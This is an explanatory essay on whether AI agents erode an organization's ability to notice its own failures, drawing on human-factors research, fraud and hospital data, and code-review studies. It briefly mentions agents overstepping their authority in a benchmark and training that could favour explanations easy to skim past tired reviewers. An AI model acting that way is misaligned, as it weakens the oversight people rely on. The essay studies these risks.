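# Whether deploying AI agents weakens an organization's ability to notice its own failures

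## How organizations notice failures and what agents change

Organizations learn about many of their own mistakes from people who weren't looking for them. A clerk sees the wrong amount on an invoice, a colleague asks where a file went, a manager finds inconsistencies in a report, or a customer phones to complain. These people notice mistakes because they are doing the work, working near it, or paying for it.

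AI agents are systems that carry out whole tasks with little human direction. When they take over work, some of the people who used to do it are no longer there to notice when something goes wrong. But agents can also leave detailed records, which other software can search far faster than an auditor could. Deploying agents might therefore weaken or strengthen an organization's ability to notice its own failures.

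### Agents, deployers and silent failures

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools and changing things in other systems, with limited human direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes agents as systems that pursue goals users often set in ordinary language, have tools such as a web browser and a memory, and need far less oversight or help than earlier systems did. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary software: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal".

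An agent told to clear an accounts department's overdue invoices might read the emails, match the purchase orders, update a supplier's bank details and send the money, working out these steps as it runs. A script that pays every approved invoice on the last Friday of the month is not an agent, because a programmer fixed its steps in advance. A tester can inspect the script's whole procedure before it runs, but not the agent's. As Foster points out, the agent also acts between people's checks, so nobody may be watching when it makes an important choice.

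The deployer is the organization that uses an agent. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI, defines a deployer as any person or body "using an AI system under its authority". It distinguishes the deployer from the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market. If an insurer settles claims with a software company's agent, the insurer is the deployer and the software company is the provider. The software company may know a great deal about how often its agent makes mistakes in general without knowing whether it paid a particular claim twice.

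Situation awareness is the human-factors term for knowing what is going on around you. Mica Endsley, who first formally defined it in 1988, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. A warehouse manager reaches the first level when she reads that the stock of a certain valve has dropped to 40. She reaches the second when she works out that the cause is two missed deliveries from the supplier rather than a jump in sales, and the third when she realizes that the assembly line will stop on Thursday. An agent that reorders valves by itself may leave her at the first level, knowing only that the stock is 40. Critics object that the concept easily becomes circular, because investigators infer from an operator's bad response that the operator lost awareness, and then blame the response on the lost awareness. Counting the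 failures that people caught avoids this circularity.

Siloed data are records that are kept in separate systems or departments and that nobody routinely compares. A retailer's customer-service system may show a refund for a returned television while the warehouse system has no record of receiving it. Neither department can see the problem from its own records alone.

A silent failure raises no error or alarm, so the work looks complete. For example, an agent might mark a refund "completed" after the bank has rejected the payment. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes another case, from a personal-assistant system that Wu runs. A new daily analysis job passed its tests and was added to the job registry, but it never ran because nobody had added it to the scheduler. Because the job never started, it wrote no log that could have shown the problem.

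*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) examined 36 AI incidents from court documents, regulatory filings and other public sources, and classed 53% of them as silent, meaning that they surfaced only through an audit, a user complaint or a manual review, weeks to months later. The sample is small and includes only incidents that became public, so the percentage shouldn't be applied to everyday office work. The paper's distinction between two kinds of blindness is more useful. Blindness is "incidental" when an available check would have revealed the failure but nobody had installed it, and "structural" when no check based on the available signals could have distinguished the failure from normal operation. An organization can fix incidental blindness by adding the missing check, but structural blindness requires a new source of information, such as a person comparing the output with the original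 documents.

### The detection chain

For an organization to respond to a failure, five things have to happen. Someone or something records a trace of it. Someone sees the trace, recognizes it as a sign of failure, and passes it to a person with authority, who then acts.

Suppose a wholesaler pays a supplier twice. Before agents, the clerk who made the payments left a trace by entering both in the ledger. A colleague came across them while reconciling the bank statement. She recognized the second payment as a mistake because she knew this supplier bills once a month. She told the finance manager, who got the money back. If she had been on holiday, the supplier might have phoned instead. Customers and suppliers can start this chain from outside, though usually later and with some embarrassment for the organization.

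Fraud investigations give an idea of how often these bystanders expose failures. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, collects cases of employees cheating their employers. In the 2,402 cases covered by ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, so employee tips exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds (55% of 43%). Fraud is an unusual failure because the culprit normally tries to hide it, but these cases do show who noticed. An accounts department that runs on agents has fewer employees who could send a tip.

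The chance of getting through the whole chain is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(response) = P(recorded) × P(seen, if recorded) × P(recognized, if seen) × P(passed on, if recognized) × P(acted on, if passed on)

Here is the product worked out for the same department with staff and with agents. The figures are invented, purely to show the arithmetic.

| Step | With staff | With agents |
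|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Seen | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Recognized | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Passed on | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Acted on | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Whole chain | about 0.60 | about 0.30 |

None of the staff figures looks bad on its own, but the department still loses four failures in ten because the success rates of the five steps multiply.

With agents, the first figure goes up because software can log every action it takes. The second falls a long way because fewer people handle the work. Wu's system illustrates why that matters. In 22 incidents that stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days, a person reading the system's output made the discovery roughly 70% of the time, while more than 4,000 automated tests stayed green through most of them. (This overstates the human advantage, since Wu counted only incidents that the automated checks had already missed, and it is one person's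 system rather than a company's.)

The recognition figure drops for two reasons. People who only supervise may lose their feel for the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends this "out-of-the-loop" problem to agents. The mistakes can also be hard to tell from good work. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified incidents in which repair or recovery from an error had broken down. In 114 of the 152 incidents that involved less autonomous systems, the error was in a delivered output that looked the same as a correct one. The last two figures are slightly lower on the assumption that staff are less sure whom to tell about an agent's mistake and managers are less sure what to do about it.

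Changing one number at a time shows which step matters most. Giving the agent department perfect records, which raises 0.98 to 1, moves the chain only from 0.300 to 0.306. Restoring the observers instead, which raises "seen" from 0.50 to 0.85, moves it to 0.51. Better logging alone makes almost no difference in this example because the records were already good. The result could easily be different in a department that kept poor records to begin with.

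Each probability in the formula applies only to the failures that made it through the step before, so the formula doesn't assume that the steps are independent. If agents stop making the obvious mistakes, the remaining ones may be harder to see and recognize, and the old figures no longer apply. The formula also follows a single route, while real organizations have several. For example, the department could add an AI monitor, a second system that reads the agent's actions and flags suspected problems. If this route catches half of all failures independently of the staff, the chance that at least one route works is 1 − (0.70 × 0.50), or 0.65, which is better than the original staff managed. The gain shrinks towards zero if the monitor misses the same failures that the staff miss.

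### Failing more and noticing less

So far the example concerns only the detection rate, which is the share of failures that the organization catches. Agents can improve this rate while worsening the failure rate, which is the share of tasks that go wrong, or the reverse.

Suppose a department's staff complete 1,000 tasks and 4% of them fail. If the department catches 60% of these 40 failures, 16 go unnoticed. A failure counts as unnoticed if it drops out anywhere along the chain, even if a colleague spotted it and a manager ignored it. Agents are cheap to run, so the department now completes 10,000 tasks, and only 2% of them fail. If it catches 30% of these 200 failures, 140 go unnoticed.

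| Invented scenario | Tasks | Failure rate | Detection rate | Unnoticed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,000 | 4% | 60% | 16 |
| Agents, same workload | 1,000 | 2% | 30% | 14 |
| Agents, more work, detection unchanged | 10,000 | 2% | 60% | 80 |
| Agents, more work, detection halved | 10,000 | 2% | 30% | 140 |
| Agents, more work, detection improved | 10,000 | 2% | 95% | 10 |

With an equal workload, the agents leave slightly fewer failures unnoticed (14 against 16), even though the department has become half as good at noticing them. Most of the damage in the fourth row comes from volume combined with weak detection. That result reverses if detection rises above 92%, the break-even point at which 200 failures leave 16 unnoticed. To reach 92% through a single chain, each of the five steps would have to work more than 98% of the time. That would be hard for people to achieve, though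 several independent routes could together reach 92% with less reliable steps.

The manager of this department sees only the failures that someone caught. With staff, she saw 24 in 1,000 tasks, or 2.4%. With agents, she sees 60 in 10,000, or 0.6%. The failure rate in her reports has fallen by a factor of four, but the true rate has only halved. The rest of the apparent improvement is because a smaller share of failures is being caught.

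Some evidence suggests that the failures agents still make tend to be ones a routine check won't find. *CoworkerBench* (2026) put agents to work in a simulated organization and graded them on technical checks, such as whether a schedule was right, and organizational ones, such as whether an offer was the agent's to make. Agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of the organizational ones. On tasks with both kinds of check, the strongest agents had 305 failed runs. In 79% of those, every technical check passed, so a reviewer who checked only the technical work would have found nothing wrong.

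### What would count as erosion

An organization has become worse at noticing its failures if it catches a smaller share of them, if it takes longer to catch them, or if outsiders find more of them first. A rise in the number of failures doesn't mean it has become worse at noticing them, and neither does a rise in the number of unnoticed failures if a larger workload alone explains it.

Computer security already tracks two of these measures. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found that in its 2025 investigations the victims had detected the first evidence of a break-in themselves 52% of the time, up from 43% the year before. Outside parties told them in 34% of cases, and the attackers in 14%. But the median time that intruders went undetected rose from 11 days to 14, so noticing improved by the first measure and worsened by the second. The share of break-ins that victims detect themselves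 also depends on the mix of failures. Ransomware gangs announce themselves because they want to be paid, so a year with more ransomware raises the share that outsiders report, even if no company has become less watchful.

The share of failures caught is the most direct measure, but it is the hardest to get because it requires a count of the failures the organization missed. Time to detection has a related weakness because it leaves out failures that nobody ever finds. Claims about an organization's capacity to check also have to be specific. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) argues that such claims become informative once they specify what people must detect and what evidence remains when a check is lost. For example, an auditor could more easily investigate whether reviewers catch fewer duplicate payments since an agent took over the bank reconciliation than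 whether reviewers are getting worse in general.

### The human baseline

All of these are comparisons with how organizations detected failures before agents, which was often poorly. The typical fraud in ACFE's collection ran for 12 months before anyone detected it, and that figure excludes frauds that are still running.

Hospitals provide a better baseline because the failures they missed have been counted. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) identified harm events among hospital patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, then checked whether the hospitals' own systems had captured them. Half were missing, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture, and even fewer led to improvements.

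The reasons staff gave point mostly to the recognition step. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, staff did not regard 46% of the missed events as harm, explaining them as known complications or side effects. Another 20% were hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease. For 16%, reporting wasn't standard practice because the events fell outside the hospital's criteria. Staff conceded that only 8% of the missed events were ones they should have captured. Trained professionals working next to the patient still missed about half of the harm events.

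Detection rates can also change for reasons unrelated to automation. An earlier review by HHS OIG estimated that incident reporting systems captured 14% of harm events. Staff had not perceived 61% of events as reportable, and the remaining 25% were of a kind they usually reported but had not reported this time. Some of the increase from 14% to about half may come from counting differently, because the later review also gave credit for events that other surveillance systems picked up.

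A deployer that finds it misses half of its agents' failures therefore can't conclude that the agents are to blame. It would need to know what share of failures went unnoticed when staff did the same kind of work. *CoworkerBench* made a similar comparison for failure rates. It had professionals do 27 tasks in the agents' place and graded them on the same checks. The average agent beat them by 26 percentage points on technical checks and by 21 on most organizational ones. On discretion and fairness, the agent's lead was one point, too small to distinguish from zero. A similar test of detection would plant the same mistakes in staff's work and in agents' work, then count how many the organization caught in each.

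## What supervising automation does to attention and skill

When a machine takes over a job, the employer often keeps someone on to watch it and step in if it goes wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that supervising the machine can be harder than doing the job, because automation takes away the practice and knowledge that a good supervisor needs. Her examples came mostly from industrial plants, with a few from aircraft.

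An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has only watched the controls for a long time may handle them like a beginner. The operator also has to take over just when something unusual has happened, when the job needs more skill than normal.

Knowledge fades as well, because people learn how a plant behaves by running it and seeing what their decisions do. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this. She reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. In manually run plants, some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant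 was doing, but someone who has to respond to an alarm immediately has no time for that.

Even watching an automated system is difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which people couldn't effectively monitor a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Software therefore has to monitor the system and sound an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". And if a company installed the computer because it makes better and faster decisions than people, the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

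Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. A thermostat, for example, can keep a house at 20 degrees by running a failing boiler for longer and longer, and the people in the house notice nothing until the boiler can't keep up. An AI agent could do something similar in an accounts department. If a supplier's invoices start arriving with the wrong order numbers, a clerk would get stuck and phone the supplier, while an agent might match each invoice to the most similar order and carry on. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

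Her five-page paper reports no experiment of her own. It is useful here because it describes several ways supervision could go wrong, which later researchers could test.

### How watching differs from doing

When an insurance claims handler settled claims herself, she had to work out whether the policy covered the damage before she could choose an amount. Now that she approves settlements made by an agent, she can read the same file passively and click to approve. As a result, people who only monitor automation become less able to detect its failures and take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

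She also gets less feedback. The bank used to tell her when a payment bounced, and customers told her when she had misread a form, but these messages may now go to the agent. Tan et al. describe automation that becomes less reliable without any explicit sign, so operators have to infer the change from occasional errors while they carry on with the task.

Suppose the handler reviews 50 claims a day and the agent's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. Even if she spots every error, she will see at most one on 40% of days after the change, and she would have seen two or more on 26% of days before it. She can therefore learn very little from one day's work, and would have to keep count for a couple of weeks to be reasonably sure that anything had changed.

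Meanwhile she learns to trust the agent. If each claim takes two minutes to check and one in 300 is wrong, she finds one error for every ten hours of checking. Reading less carefully might be sensible if the errors do little harm. Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works, so a researcher who diagnoses it needs some idea of how much checking is enough.

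Automation bias is the related tendency to follow an automated system's advice despite evidence against it. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues demonstrated it in the 1990s by giving pilots in a flight simulator a false automated warning of an engine fire. All the pilots who got the warning shut the engine down, although they had said in interviews that they wouldn't do so on such a warning alone.

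Finally, the handler loses skill from lack of practice, probably over months or years, while attention can lapse within minutes. Most of the classic experiments lasted no more than a few hours, so they are much better evidence about attention and trust than about lost skill.

### Experiments on attention and trust

In 1995 Mica Endsley and a colleague used a navigation task to test the effect of passive processing. An expert system, an early kind of AI that applies rules written by specialists, took over varying amounts of the decision-making and then failed. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. The automation had mainly reduced their understanding of the information on the screen, not their perception of it. The researchers concluded that the most likely cause of this loss was the shift from active to passive processing.

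Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested complacency by having 24 adults operate a simulated aircraft. Each person used a joystick to keep a target centred and managed the fuel by hand, while software monitored four gauges and corrected any that drifted. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions, some of which the software missed. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, so the person had to notice that the gauge's pointer had drifted. The researchers told everyone that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed.

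For some participants, the software caught the same number of the 16 malfunctions in every block, either 14 or nine. For others, it alternated between 14 and nine. Both arrangements left people with an average of 4.5 malfunctions per block to find themselves. After the fourth block, people with the alternating software were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while detection stayed low among those with the steady software. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the steady-software group improved but still didn't catch up.

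As long as the software's reliability stayed constant, how high it was didn't seem to matter. People missed about as much when the software caught nine malfunctions in 16 as when it caught 14, although the groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a real difference. If the result is right, people became complacent because the software performed predictably, even when it performed badly.

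In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported two experiments with 40 people in all. After about 20 minutes of watching gauges alongside other tasks, people were substantially worse at detecting the software's misses when its reliability was constant than when it varied. But when watching the gauges was their only task, they detected the misses very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. This suggests people were moving their attention to the tasks that needed it. An organization could respond by making review somebody's whole job. The sessions lasted only 30 minutes, though, about the limit Bainbridge gave for watching a quiet display.

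Other experiments varied which part of a task the computer took over. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided a control task into monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, then assigned these functions to the person or the computer in different combinations. Their 30 participants performed best under normal conditions when the computer carried out the chosen option, but this arrangement made it harder for them to recover after a failure. When the computer selected the option, people reported less workload and had higher situation awareness, perhaps because they had more time to observe the system. Automation therefore doesn't always make people less aware of what is happening.

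In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues look back on their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which tested whether a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance while everything works and worsens it when the automation fails. They call this expected trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The degree of automation rises when a computer takes over more stages of a task or more of the work within a stage.

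For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the conditions once by degree of automation and once by result, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
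| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages fit the lumberjack effect, but the individual experiments were mixed. For situation awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. Tau measures only how consistent the direction of an effect is, so −0.34 doesn't mean that performance fell by 34%. Too few experiments reported effect sizes for the meta-analysis to estimate how large the effects were.

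The trade-off looked much stronger in the six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose what to do. Tau for performance after a breakdown reached −0.90 in this subset, but only two of the six experiments had measured that performance. The figure would be alarming if it were reliable, because AI agents are well past the boundary between analysing information and choosing what to do.

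### Why people miss rare mistakes more often

A reviewer may become worse at spotting mistakes simply because there are fewer of them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This rise in misses is called the low-prevalence effect. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and more readily decide that nothing is there.

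No automation was involved, so the effect would also apply to someone checking a very careful colleague. But if agents make fewer mistakes than staff, people reviewing agents' work will experience the effect more often.

Better agents can leave fewer mistakes unnoticed even if reviewers miss a larger share of them. If these miss rates applied to 10,000 documents, reviewers would miss 160 of 1,000 mistakes when 10% of the documents had one, and 30 of 100 when 1% did. The higher miss rate would matter most if the rare mistakes that remained were also the serious ones.

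### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Most of this evidence comes from students doing tasks they had just learned. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis had used anyone else, and one of those four tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise. When they looked at the four experiments separately, they found little sign of the trade-off. In one with professional air traffic controllers, for example, the degree of automation made no significant difference to any of the measures. They accepted that the trade-off might be real for simple tasks, but doubted that it could predict what experts do in complicated workplaces.

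Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computer system guided the crews through realistic procedures with varying degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose as automation increased, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it would fall. The crews handled failures about equally well in every condition.

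Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment hadn't properly tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation itself breaks or gives bad advice. In the experiment, a valve in the plant didn't close, but the computer system that guided the crews kept working. A working system could well make it easier to deal with a broken valve.

The critics also objected to the measure of awareness. It tested whether operators knew which readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Each condition had only eight crews, so the experiment might have missed a real difference in how they handled failures. When the researchers asked the crews about being out of the loop, their answers did fit the lumberjack effect.

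The objection about the valve is the most important one for AI agents. An agent's supervisor has to notice two kinds of failure, those in the business and those in the agent's own work. The nuclear experiment is some evidence that automation needn't make experts worse at noticing the first kind, such as a supplier that has stopped delivering. It didn't test whether they would notice the second kind, such as an agent paying the wrong supplier.

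Other experiments on nuclear plant operation haven't settled the matter. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based versions of emergency procedures. Operators performed well with the most automated version and found it less demanding, but their situation awareness fell.

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that showing operators what the automation was doing helped when it controlled individual components. The benefit didn't reappear in their third experiment, in which the automation carried out the steps of a procedure, and they urged caution about extending the transparency principle to "agent-oriented automation". The systems they tested were not AI agents in today's sense, but carrying out a procedure is closer to an agent's work than controlling a single component.

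### Recruiters, endoscopists and programmers

Studies of people who work with AI have found some of the same problems. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with recommendations from AI systems of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI assessed the applications less accurately than those with the worse one, spent less time on each, and were more likely to accept the AI's choice automatically. The experiment is closer to office work than a flight simulator is, and the recruiters were doing a task from their own profession. But they still made the choice themselves, while an agent's supervisor may see only the finished result.

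The best-known evidence about skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations that doctors did without the AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of about a fifth.

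If the AI caused this decline, trained specialists became noticeably worse at their job within months. But the study wasn't a randomized experiment. After the AI was introduced, the patients whom doctors examined without it may have been different, or the doctors may have been busier. The study also measured how well doctors find growths without the AI, rather than how well they catch its mistakes. Catching mistakes would matter more to an organization that keeps its agents running all the time, at least until the agents broke down.

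Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which found that experienced developers take shortcuts when they review a coding agent's work. Some treated the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Others assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which are automated checks of individual pieces of a program. Developers also became "cognitively distant" from the code, which made even simple problems hard to find and fix.

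Both shortcuts rely on a proxy signal, an indicator that stands in for inspection of the work itself. This can be a reasonable way to save time, but it fails when the signal looks good despite faulty work, as happened with the passing tests in Wu's personal-assistant system. These findings don't show what share of mistakes developers miss, which researchers could measure by planting mistakes in the code.

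### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine these points into a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Overseeing an agent takes sustained attention, knowledge of the work and an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing, and they argue that working with agents weakens all three. The better the agent, the less often its supervisor has to think hard about the task, and the less prepared she is when something goes wrong. The volume of agents' output makes the problem worse, but it would exist even without that volume.

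Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval, but a tired supervisor might approve any plan with a confident explanation. If the developer counts this approval as a success, training could favour explanations that are easy to skim, which would weaken supervision further.

Experiments support the claim that people rely too much on automated advice, including advice from AI. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a chatbot's fluent writing or citations as a sign that its answer was accurate. Experiments also support the claim that people's attention to dependable automation declines, although most of these experiments used simple simulations.

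The evidence that AI use erodes thinking skills is weaker. One experiment that Mitchell and colleagues cite found reduced brain connectivity in people while they wrote essays with a language model. That doesn't show whether they later became worse at catching a model's mistakes. Developers' reports that they find supervision dull or struggle to concentrate are direct evidence about agents, but they are self-reports.

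The rest is analogy or prediction. Mitchell and colleagues rely on Bainbridge and the out-of-the-loop research to argue that supervisors of AI agents will lose attention and skill as operators of earlier automation did. The analogy is reasonable, because both jobs consist of watching something that usually works. But a control-room operator often has seconds or minutes to act, while many of an agent's mistakes can wait until the next day. A supervisor can also ask an agent, unlike an autopilot, to explain what it did, though the explanation may be wrong. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential".

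One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions for a person to authorize, which demands much more of that person. Another is that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. The second reply is plausible, but faster improvement also means fewer mistakes of the kind people have already learned to look for, so it isn't clear that supervisors will do worse overall.

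No study has followed the same supervisors for a year or more and regularly tested whether they still catch an agent's mistakes. Such a study would need a comparison group that kept doing the work by hand. For now, the evidence that supervising agents reduces attention is stronger than the evidence that it destroys skill.

### From one supervisor to a whole organization

Even if a supervisor becomes worse at noticing mistakes, her organization may not, because other people can catch what she misses. Suppose an attentive reviewer catches 60% of an agent's mistakes and a complacent one catches 40%. If two complacent reviewers check everything and their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − (0.6 × 0.6), or 64%, slightly more than the attentive reviewer catches alone.

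The misses often won't be independent. Suppose both reviewers read only the agent's summary, and the summary leaves out any sign of 30% of the mistakes. Each reviewer still catches 40% of all mistakes, but together they catch 57% rather than 64%. Each additional reviewer helps less, and no number of them could catch more than 70% unless at least one looked at something other than the summary.

People may also try less hard when they know that someone else is checking. In this example, one reviewer working alone catches 60%, so two reviewers do worse together if each catches less than about 37%. *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely as the individuals to miss problems that the automation failed to report, and to follow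 the automation when it was wrong. Both members of a crew relied on the same automation, so the experiment is weaker evidence about colleagues who get their information elsewhere.

Findings about one supervisor therefore apply best to a whole organization when everyone who might catch a mistake relies on the same agent, reads the same summaries and has stopped doing the work by hand. They apply much less well when other people come across the results in their own jobs. A warehouse worker who counts the returned televisions can notice that one is missing even if everyone supervising the refund agent has stopped paying attention, because she is still in practice and can see the shelf herself.

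Automation can also free people to notice other things. In another experiment from their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people alternate between doing three tasks by hand and handing one of them to a computer for ten minutes. People noticed at most half of the small deviations in the computer's task. But they responded faster to problems on the gauges when the computer had taken over one of the other tasks, and when they took the automated task back, they did it about as well as before. If an insurer keeps its staff instead of cutting jobs, and they spend the time that agents save them talking to customers, they might learn of failures they would never have seen in the files.

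Skill can also decline in an organization without declining in any one person. Suppose a department has ten reviewers who used to do the work by hand. Each year two of them leave, and the department replaces them with people who have only supervised agents. After five years, nobody in the department has done the work by hand. Bainbridge raised this problem for industrial plants. Testing whether individual reviewers were getting worse wouldn't reveal it, because each of the original ten might have been as good on the day they left as on the day the agents arrived.

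## When agents produce more work than people can check

Even a reviewer who stays alert and keeps her skills can only read so much in a day. A company can double its agents' output by running twice as many of them, so its reviewers can end up approving every decision without having time to understand it.

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes this problem with two rates. G is the number of decisions that need approval in a given period, and H is the number that a reviewer can properly understand in that period. While G is no higher than H, the reviewer can read the code or the payment file behind each decision. As G rises above H, she has less time for each one. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that past some threshold ratio of G to H, she stops verifying anything and approves decisions based on proxy signals, such as a row of passed tests.

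When agents produce more work than people can check, the result has been called a responsibility vacuum, a state in which nobody has both the formal authority to approve a decision and the capacity to work out, in the time available, what it does and how it could go wrong. An engineer who approves 200 code changes a day has the authority to approve them but can't understand them all. An auditor can't detect this from the approval records, because an approval after an hour's reading looks the same as one after two seconds.

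Romanchuk and Bondar argue from assumptions and present no measurements. They don't estimate the threshold, and they say their argument only requires that one exists. They limit the claim to decisions that are irreversible or where mistakes have serious consequences, such as payments and software releases. They also assume that human capacity can't keep pace with agents, that a person must approve each decision individually, and that the organization values speed over careful checking.

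### A reviewer's week

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week reviewing other people's code. Suppose a reviewer has eight hours a week and needs 20 minutes to understand each change, so she can review 24 changes a week (her H). Suppose also that each agent submits 20 changes a week, a number invented for this example.

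| Agents | Changes a week (G) | Minutes for each, shared equally | Share she could check properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 24 | 100% |
| 2 | 40 | 12 | 60% |
| 5 | 100 | 4.8 | 24% |
| 10 | 200 | 2.4 | 12% |
| 20 | 400 | 1.2 | 6% |

With ten agents, she would need about 67 hours a week to check everything properly. If she gives each change an equal 2.4 minutes, she may not understand any of them, which is the sudden collapse Romanchuk and Bondar predict. But in the same time she could read 24 changes properly and approve the other 176 unread. Her coverage would then shrink gradually as agents are added, with no threshold. The unread changes would still be in a responsibility vacuum, but she would have a real chance of catching mistakes in the ones she reads.

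### Whether capacity stays fixed

Organizations can add reviewers, but output may grow faster than their capacity to review it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The target was measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes accepted into the main code, usually after a colleague's review. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The load on each reviewer had roughly doubled, and the share of pull requests reviewed by a person had fallen from 89% to 68%.

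Reviewers elsewhere describe the same pressure. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 56% of developers who had reviewed code before AI tools arrived found it harder to keep up than before, and 22% found it easier. Asked how often they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, 47% said more often than before and 19% said less often.

AI might also increase H by helping people understand what they are reviewing. Most of the developers thought it had made their reviews better and faster, yet those who used it for review reported no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. The busiest reviewers may be the most likely to use AI, so this doesn't show that it fails to help. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reports more positive results from a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering staff published by Cisco, which sells monitoring software. In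 that survey, 86% said AI had helped them detect problems faster. Another 14% said agents had made problems harder to detect and resolve, partly because of the time they spent double-checking what the agents told them.

Mistakes that slip through also use up capacity when they come back. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, modelled a team whose tasks wait in a queue for human attention. In their model, AI can relieve an overloaded team only if

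review time + (chance that an error escapes × time to repair it) < time to do the task by hand

Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand, reviewing the AI's version takes ten, and repairing an error that review misses takes three hours. If review misses an error in 5% of tasks, using AI takes an average of 19 minutes per task, including repairs, and the team saves time. If it misses one in 15% of tasks, the average rises to 37 minutes, which is longer than doing the task by hand. To benefit, the team also has to use AI for enough of its tasks.

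The model predicts that reviewers in a congested team will rationally check less, because every minute spent on one draft delays everything behind it. Like *The Responsibility Vacuum*, it is a theoretical argument, not a measurement. It also counts only errors that come back as repair work. Unnoticed errors create none, so a team could look less busy because it is missing more of them.

### Approving some decisions and not others

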